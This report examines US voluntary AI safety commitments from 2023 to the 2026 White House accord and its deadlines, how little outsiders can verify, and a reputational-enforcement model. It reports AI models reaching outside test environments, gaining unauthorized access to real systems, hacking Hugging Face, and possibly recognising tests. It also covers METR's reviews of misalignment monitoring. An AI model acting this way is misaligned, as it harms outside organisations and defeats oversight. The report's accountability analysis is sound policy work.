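# Voluntary AI safety commitments to the US government: unverified promises and reputation as their enforcement

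## What AI companies have promised the US government

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States have made safety promises to the federal government. That year they told the Biden White House that they would test new models before release, guard them against theft and report publicly on what the models can do. Some of them later agreed to let a center in the Commerce Department test their models, and in 2026 several joined a voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, and on December 3 the same companies accepted dates for carrying it out. No federal statute required these commitments, and none of them includes a penalty for breaking it.

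A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that names no penalty for breach. Publishing test results because a statute demands them is not a voluntary commitment, and neither is a contract to pay damages for missing a date. Most of the promises concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the summer of 2023, but a new model of the same ability would not be one today.

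Verification means establishing, from evidence the company does not control, whether it did what it promised. A company's own statement that it tested a model is not verification, even if it is honest, because the company controls the evidence. Enforcement means penalizing a company for breaking its promise. A fine is the familiar penalty, but customers can also penalize a company by leaving. Enforcement relies on verification because it is hard to punish a breach that nobody outside the company can establish.

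### The eight commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House grouped the eight promises under safety (the first two below), security (the next two) and trust (the remaining four). In plain words, the companies promised to:

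1. Test new models before release by red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Outside experts would take part as well as staff, and the tests would look at biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias, among other things.
2. Work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous new capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
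3. Invest in security against hackers and disloyal insiders, to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model.
4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties.
5. Develop ways for people to tell that audio or images came from an AI system, such as watermarks or records of origin. Text falls outside this promise.
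6. Publish reports on significant new models that cover their capabilities, their limits, the uses they suit and do not suit, and their risks to society.
7. Give priority to research on AI's risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop frontier systems that help with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the eight promises are much more specific than others. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report on a new model. But a promise to work "toward" information sharing lets each company decide how much is enough, and the last promise comes close to describing what the companies planned to do anyway.

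Commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) that are more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023. The White House listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass to be covered. The commitments therefore don't require a company to red-team or report on models it had already released, or on a new model that only equals GPT-4. This limit applies to the promises on red-teaming, weights, flaw-finding, watermarks and public reports, but not to those on information sharing, research into social risks and work on large problems, because those mention no particular model.

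How much the clause excludes today depends on whether its threshold is fixed or rises with the industry's best models. If it is fixed at the July 2023 level, nearly every serious release now passes it, so the clause excludes little. If it rises, a company that trails the leaders is never covered. The list of named models favors the fixed reading. Nobody defined overall power or said who would measure it, so each company decides whether its own models are covered.

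Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth on July 26, 2024. Nvidia mostly sells chips, and Scale AI was known for supplying training data, so some of the eight promises applied less to them than to OpenAI or Google. Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (also called xAI or SpaceX in reports), was not among the sixteen.

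The companies set no end date for the commitments but said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, so the change of president in January 2025 did not end them. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI that month did not end them either, because the companies had made the commitments three months before the order and the commitments did not depend on it.

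### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In 2023 the companies promised to test their models themselves or with experts they chose. The next promises added a government tester, the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which is normally not legally enforceable. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and work with it on research into how to measure and reduce the models' risks. The institute and its British counterpart published results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December.

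The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and its work with the two companies continued under that name. The center took its present name, CAISSI, in 2026. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the blog post *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026). The blogger connects the timing with Anthropic's plans for a wider release of Mythos, a model that safety experts feared could attack critical infrastructure on its own.

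Those additions would bring the total to five companies. But a blog post is weak evidence for the current list, and such agreements can lapse without announcement, so five is more reliable as a count of companies that have ever signed than of agreements still in force. Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord, appear in neither round.

The 2024 agreements gave the government's testers access to models and a chance to tell the developer what they found, but the developer still decided whether to release the model. The same blogger's term for the center, "federal gatekeeper", is therefore too strong.

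### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump made prerelease testing more formal by signing Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". He signed it without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order also covers hiring, a cybersecurity clearinghouse and the defenses of federal agencies. Its main measure is a voluntary framework for the government to review what the order calls "covered frontier models" before their public release.

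Trump's order lets companies choose whether to take part, so it is not quite the full circle that PPC Land describes. Biden's order, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier on his first day back in office, required developers of models above a set amount of computing power to report their safety test results to the government. Trump's scheme could go further in one respect, because government testers may handle participating companies' models themselves, whereas Biden's officials could have relied on the developers' own results.

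A participating company opens a covered model to testing up to 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could give testers only a week and still be within the framework, which may be too short for models whose dangerous abilities take time and skill to draw out. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, so officials cannot turn the review into a permit required for release. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House explains that government should act as a partner to innovators and that the goal is to get the best and safest technology into use quickly.

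The framework was ready by early August 2026, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev. He argues that the companies got a fair amount in return: protection for their intellectual property, early access for trusted partners, government cover, and a hand in setting the threshold above which a model counts as covered. If he is right, the last of these would matter most, because a company that helps set the threshold helps decide which of its own models the government will see.

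### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six executives signed the 2026 accord at the White House on September 29, after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The "super intelligence" in that title is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the accord concerns the models that companies train and sell now.

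Much of the text came from the industry. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reporting by Semafor and Politico that traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg brought the idea to Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been among the original seven companies in 2023, did not sign, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch.

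News reports use two names for the same document. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI. The signatures, the four promises and the quoted sentences all match, and reporters who used different names linked to the same post on Truth Social, Trump's social media site. The document has two pages, one of them for signatures, and most likely carries both names, one as the title and the other as a heading.

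The signatories set out what they call "four layers of controls and audits", starting inside the company and working outward and upward.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, which is roughly whether a model does what its developers intend. This monitoring should run through training and deployment and cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the document as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company should also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is the most demanding commitment in the accord because it specifies a result, which a company could fail to achieve even if it monitors its models diligently.

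The second layer is a team inside the company that checks on the first. It should confirm that "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and make sure that someone fixes any problems. Banks have long used a similar division, with separate departments for taking risks, checking the risk-takers and auditing the checkers. How well this works depends on how independent the checkers are from the people they check, and the accord leaves each company to decide that.

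Under the third layer, each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended. A company could meet this layer in full with a weak control, as long as the auditor finds that it works as designed. To judge a control too weak, the auditor needs a standard, and the signatories adopted none. They agreed to meet regularly to work on standards and best practices. Deutscher mentions one candidate for such a standard, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American corporations.

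The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it should make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but none of the layers sends reports to customers, the public or the government.

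Deutscher observes that the companies had put several of the measures in place before they signed, and that leading developers already had guardrails like those the first layer describes. For those measures, the accord added a promise to continue them. That has some value, since a company that later drops one also breaks a promise.

Reporters have described the accord's wording very differently. The webindia123 story says it "mandates" the four layers, while Deutscher writes that it "urges" companies to adopt them. The accord itself says that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" implement the four layers. Taken alone, that is a view about good conduct across the industry, which a company could endorse without promising anything. The promise comes at the end, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Together, the two passages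 amount to a voluntary commitment by the six, but they leave a lawyer or press officer some room for interpretation, since the only sentence of commitment refers back to a list of things that companies should do.

In the same closing passage, the signatories write that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that the controls and audits are critical whether or not a law requires them. This is more guarded than in 2023, when the companies treated their promises as a stopgap until regulation arrived. The signatories now allow that a law might make sense one day but don't commit to supporting one, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reasonably calls the reference vague. Participants also disagreed about what should come next. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while David Sacks, who advises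 Trump on AI, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety and did not suggest that more was needed.

The signatories set no penalty for breaking these commitments and named no body to decide whether a company has broken them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies appear free to pick their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding". He also said that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these remarks is part of the accord itself. Amodei told the same reporters that the mechanism for addressing the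 risks was "still under discussion".

The accord covers fewer topics than the 2023 commitments but says more about how a company runs itself. It adds a board committee and an outside check on internal controls, and omits watermarks, bounties for outsiders who find flaws, and research on discrimination. The largest difference is that the accord has no equivalent of the sixth 2023 commitment, under which companies publish reports on significant new models. Of the accord's six signatories, only SpaceXAI had not joined the 2023 commitments.

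### The December deadlines

The September text set no deadlines. The companies were given dates on December 3, 2026, when all six met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Ashley Gold of Semafor reported the dates that day, citing an administration official, and the White House published them that evening in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes parts of the statement. The table combines these two accounts.

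| Date | What each company is to do | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Promised outright |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Promised outright |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Promised outright |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Promised outright |
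| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | Only aimed at |

The last entry is the weak one. Under the statement, each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose directors first meet in March has not broken its promise. The soft wording is odd because a board can call a meeting at short notice, whereas finding an auditor and writing internal standards take time. The accord itself also gives the committee the continuing job of overseeing the controls and making sure that problems get fixed, and a single meeting is a small part of that.

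The firm entries also leave a good deal open. Hiring an auditor only requires signing an engagement letter, and Stan notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. Auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so for their first weeks they may have no agreed standard to check a company against. The White House also did not say what the minimum should contain. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own, in which case six companies could meet the January date with six quite different documents.

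Still, the dates make the accord a more definite promise than it was in September. From January 1, 2027, whether Meta or Nvidia has an external auditor will be a yes-or-no question. Outsiders may not learn the answer, though. Of the five items, only the roadmap comes with a promise to announce anything, so a company could hire its auditor on time without ever naming the firm.

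## What the government can and cannot check

To hold a company to a promise, someone has to see what the company did, judge whether that meets the promise, and act on the judgment. A health inspector can enter a restaurant's kitchen, compare what she finds with a written code, and close the restaurant. No one in the federal government has all three powers over the AI companies' voluntary commitments.

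The nonprofit BBB National Programs distinguishes review from accountability in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). In a review, companies and officials exchange information and learn about risks. Accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to assess whether a company keeps its stated commitments. The nonprofit runs self-regulation programs for industry, so it has an interest in recommending more of them. The distinction is still sound, and most of what the US government has obtained from AI companies since 2023 is review.

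### Who sees, who judges and who acts

The 2023 commitments left checking to the companies. The White House obtained no right to inspect their records or test their models, and it named no official to decide whether a company had done enough. Under the testing agreements of 2024, federal staff could examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company.

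*Executive Order 14409* lets officials see more than before, if the developer agrees. Under the text published in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model's hacking ability is high enough to make it a "covered frontier model". But nobody has the job of deciding whether a company kept its word, and officials cannot use the review to delay a release. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority for the government to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web, but Trump rejected it on May 21 because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI.

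On paper, the 2026 accord assigns all three tasks. The internal team and the external auditor see and judge, and the board committee acts. But they all owe their roles to the company, and none reports to the government. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' progress, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The task force behind the December deadlines can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor, but no company has promised to show anyone the contract.

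Officials can act forcefully under other laws. BBB National Programs recounts that on June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took export-control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This went further than anything in the voluntary commitments, but it depended on what the model could do. A company could therefore face the same treatment even if it kept all its promises, and might face none for breaking them with a less capable model.

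### What evidence would settle each promise

The table lists the promises. Its last column covers people outside both the company and the government, such as researchers, journalists and customers.

| Promise | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence | What outsiders can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023:** red-team new models before release | Test plans, dates and full results | The company and any outside testers | Part of the work, from published results |
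| **2023:** share information about risks | Records of what the company knew and what it passed on | The company; recipients hold part | Very little |
| **2023:** protect unreleased model weights | Security plans, results of test break-ins, records of thefts | The company and its security contractors | Almost nothing, unless a theft becomes public |
| **2023:** reward outsiders who find flaws | Terms of the program and the company's responses to reports | The public holds the terms; researchers know how the company treated them | Whether a program exists, and something of how it works |
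| **2023:** label AI audio and images | The product's output | Anyone who can use the product | Most of it, by testing |
| **2023:** publish reports on new models | The reports | The public | Whether a report exists and what it covers, but not whether it is complete |
| **2023:** prioritize research on social risks | Budgets and staffing, plus an agreed measure of priority | The company holds the figures; no agreed measure exists | That some research exists |
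| **2023:** build systems for large problems | Projects and their results | The company and its partners | That some projects exist |
| **Order 14409:** open covered models to federal review | Which models officials received, when and for how long | The company and federal agencies | Only what either side announces |
| **2026:** monitor models for dangerous abilities and misalignment | Monitoring logs, alerts and staff responses | The company | Almost nothing |
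| **2026:** prevent models from hacking other systems | Activity logs and the victims' own records | The company and the victims | Failures that a victim or the company reveals |
| **2026:** have an internal team check the controls | The team's reports and proof of its independence | The company | Almost nothing |
| **2026:** engage an external auditor | The contract and the audit report | The company and the auditor | The auditor's name, if someone announces it |
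| **2026:** have a board committee oversee the work | Minutes and the reports that directors received | The directors | Perhaps that the committee exists |

Labeling is the easiest promise to check because the evidence is in the product's output. A researcher can generate a hundred images, crop and compress them, and see whether the label survives. She doesn't need anyone's permission unless the watermark is hidden and only the company's detector can read it.

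A published test report is weaker evidence because the company chose which tests to run and which results to print. A specialist can tell whether the tests look serious, but not whether the company left out a bad result. An outside tester who is free to publish her own account reduces this problem, at least for the tests she ran.

Publishing a full description of how a company protects its model weights would help thieves, so even a company with excellent security has good reason to say little. Low public scores on the promise to secure weights may therefore reflect silence as well as poor defenses. A trusted inspector could examine the defenses in private and publish only a verdict, but none of the commitments gives a federal inspector that right.

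Even with access to every company document, nobody could determine whether a company had kept its promise to prioritize research on social risks, because the signatories never chose a way to measure priority. If a company raised its spending on such work from 2% of its research budget to 4% the next year, some readers would call that a priority because the share had doubled, while others would disagree because 96% still went to other research.

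### Testing a model is not inspecting a company

Suppose a developer gives federal testers a new model two weeks before release. The testers can find out whether it helps with a cyberattack, how easily a hostile user gets around its safeguards, and perhaps whether it tries to mislead them. These results apply to one version of one model. They do not show whether the company did its own red-teaming, whether its staff read the alerts from their monitoring system, how well the company guards the weights, or whether it is using a more capable model internally.

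Anthropic's incidents this year show how much checking depends on records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Testing Claude in a properly isolated environment would not have revealed that error, because the evidence was in the transcripts of the earlier tests.

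Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as severe.

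Preparing records for an outsider exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search, which is a good argument for giving outsiders records as well as models. But this isn't outside verification of the final result, because Anthropic chose which transcripts to search and used its own model to read them, and the public can't repeat the search.

For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, recommends that auditors examine the whole organization, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. Executive Order 14409 might bring federal review somewhat closer to this approach. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the review could face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming. Officials would learn something about a developer's conduct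 from the answers, but the developer can decline to give them.

### The unreleased review framework

Officials finished designing the federal review in early August 2026 and showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Only selected companies that might take part would know the details.

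For the central test, Trump ordered the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Because the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, a model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the review.

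There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and the questions might show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about. Those reasons don't apply to the names of participating companies, the number of models they submitted or the number of days testers had. Without that information, the public has to trust companies that say they took part, and those that stayed out don't have to disclose it.

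The review is narrower than "prerelease inspection" suggests, because its window of up to 30 days comes before a developer gives early access to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers and officials choose those partners together. The Congressional Research Service says the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these has happened.

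### CAISSI's powers and independence

CAISI has the most direct experience in government of testing frontier models for safety, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It cannot fine a company or block a release. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the center in charge of national-security assessments of AI models and told regulators to explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law, according to Insurance Journal (2026). An agency with enforcement powers could therefore act on CAISI's findings. But the 2026 order gives the decision about covered models to the NSA. It does not mention the center and gives its parent institute only a consulting role.

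The center is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on November 8. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

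Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relays reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the center about six months earlier.

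Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize the center's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The division has $10 million a year and could use both. Neither report contains evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the worry is still hard to dismiss because a change would be difficult to detect now that the center no longer publishes. Kratsios also attended the meeting at which the six companies agreed on their deadlines, according to Stan. If the reports about CAISSI are right, a White House official who helps manage the government's testers also has a stake in the success of a voluntary accord with the companies they test.

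### Who the external auditor works for

The accord relies on an external auditor for the checking that the government does not do. The company picks the auditor and agrees the terms, including the fee and what the auditor may see. It could therefore arrange a strict audit, or it could hire a friendly firm, show it a few documents and keep the result private. Outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

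Public companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, so a fee from the client does not by itself make an audit worthless. But financial auditors follow common standards, answer to a regulator and sign an opinion that investors can read. AI audits have little of this so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists credible oversight of auditors, many more auditors and clear liability rules among the conditions for a working system. It also proposes "AI Assurance Levels", which would tell readers how much an audit can establish. The lowest level would be the baseline for frontier AI, and the most advanced developers would aim for the next one soon. Without such a scale, a brief document review and a six-month inspection could both count as an audit under the accord.

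The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that leading AI companies set up, holds that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring independence, specialized skills and a fresh perspective. This is true, but the internal teams also have an interest in a good result.

METR, which runs on donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, offers an alternative to a paid auditor, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage. In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun work on nearly the same terms as its own risk-assessment team, with company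 hardware and desks. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis the METR staff publish.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The comparison with bank supervisors is indeed too generous, because a supervisor's access comes from the law and a bank cannot revoke it after an unwelcome report.

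METR has disagreed with Anthropic at least once, which weakens the charge that it is too close to the company to do so. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. However, evaluators like METR can reach such findings only while the company gives them access.

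### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Its reasons include that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit most of the harm if the company were wrong.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That matters for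 later models, because METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low weakens as capabilities grow.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Some of these examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from the public version alone.

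The reviewers still worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test the company's reasoning but could not check its facts against the underlying records. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part. The reviewers disclosed this and reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed publication, readers might not have learned of the veto.

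METR had greater access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and added that the models in use on July 15 had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. Verifiers need to be able to check whether a model has crossed such a threshold, because its developer may then face new duties.

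Even this review established only what was plausible, and it covered one company, which had invited the reviewers in. The other five signatories have promised an auditor, but that promise doesn't require them to grant this much access or share the report beyond their boards.

### Trump's doubt about outsiders

When Trump presented the accord, he suggested that outside inspection was hardly practical. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that he told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, and that he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies.

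Outsiders had already done what he described. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the accord's six signatories, with the companies' participation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise as a pilot. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has done similar work. It reported unsanctioned behavior by an agent while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

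Trump has a point about complexity, but it hinders judging the models more than inspecting them. Evaluators can get access to the models and still be unsure what they have found. Anthropic lists among the limits of its own risk assessment that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, in which case good behavior during testing is weaker evidence than it seems. The company's own staff face this problem as much as outsiders do, so it is a poor reason to rely on self-policing. The main limit on what outsiders can inspect is that they need the company's permission.

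### Staff who speak up

Employees already have the access that outsiders lack, and some of what the public knows about the companies comes from them or their internal messages rather than from audits or federal reviews. On the day of the accord, for example, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity for months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the story, internal emails showed executives calling for faster testing of models, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

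Employee disclosures are a haphazard form of verification because they depend on someone being willing to risk their career, and they usually come after the damage is done. An employee may also have incomplete information or a grievance. But employees can reveal what a company's official account leaves out, and the prospect of a leak may discourage managers from making claims they know to be false.

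An external auditor under the accord will depend on the same employees to explain what the records leave out. Employees who are unsure which conversations with an auditor are allowed have a strong reason to talk to the auditor less. The accord does not protect staff who report a broken promise, and it names no federal office where they could report one.

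## Economic theory of when reputation makes a firm keep its word

Without a federal penalty, a company that breaks a voluntary commitment mostly risks its reputation. A reputational penalty is the loss a company suffers, apart from fines and damages, because customers, investors, staff or officials trust it less. Around 1980, economists began to model formally when this loss is enough to keep a firm honest. They found that reputation can work with surprisingly little monitoring, but only if several other conditions hold.

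### A model of a broken promise

Suppose a company can gain an amount *g* by breaking a promise, for instance by skipping two months of safety tests and releasing an AI model early. With probability *p*, the people whose trust it needs find out. If they do, it loses future trust worth *L* in today's money. A company that cares only about money compares a certain gain of *g* with an average loss of *p* times *L*, so it keeps its promise when

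*p* × *L* ≥ *g*.

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the lowest chance of exposure that is enough to deter a breach, which is *g*/*L*.

Suppose trust brings a company $200 million a year, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. If that income would continue forever, it is worth $200 million divided by 0.10, so *L* is $2 billion. If breaking the promise gains $100 million, the threshold is 100/2,000, or 5%, which means the company would just about keep its word if it expected outsiders to catch one breach in twenty.

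The 5% depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes them one at a time and then all together.

| Change | Gain from breach (*g*) | Loss if exposed (*L*) | Lowest sufficient chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% |
| The company discounts the future at 25% | $100 million | $800 million | 12.5% |
| Half the loss falls on rivals | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
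| A race raises the gain | $500 million | $2 billion | 25% |
| All three | $500 million | $400 million | 125% |

A company might discount at 25% because it is short of cash, or because its managers think the next two years will decide the market. Half the loss falls on rivals if the public blames "the AI companies" rather than the one that broke its promise. A race raises the gain from breaking the promise, because a two-month delay loses the company more when a competitor is about to release. With all three changes, the chance of exposure needed to deter the company is above 100%, so even certain exposure would not be enough.

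If the yearly value of trust instead grows by 5% a year, *L* becomes $200 million divided by 0.05, or $4 billion, and the threshold falls to 2.5%. Delayed discovery raises the threshold. If a breach in the original example always takes five years to come out, the loss is worth only about $1.24 billion today and the threshold is 8%.

*p* depends on whether someone discovers the breach and whether the news reaches people whose trust the company needs. Suppose leaks and accidents alone give a 3% chance of exposure. The company then hires an auditor who would find 80% of breaches but reports only to the board, and one in fifty of her findings gets out. The audit raises the chance of exposure to about 4.6%, still short of 5%. If the auditor published her findings, the chance would be above 80%.

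Audits under the 2026 accord are private unless a company chooses otherwise. A private audit can still help, because directors who want to keep the promise may learn of failures that managers missed or hid. But the pressure to keep the promise then comes from the directors' own motives, and reputation adds little.

### Why trust has to be profitable

The core of this argument comes from Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises and its managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that a customer who gets a shoddy product tells all the others at no cost, and that nobody trusts that seller's claims about quality again, so *p*, as defined above, is 100%.

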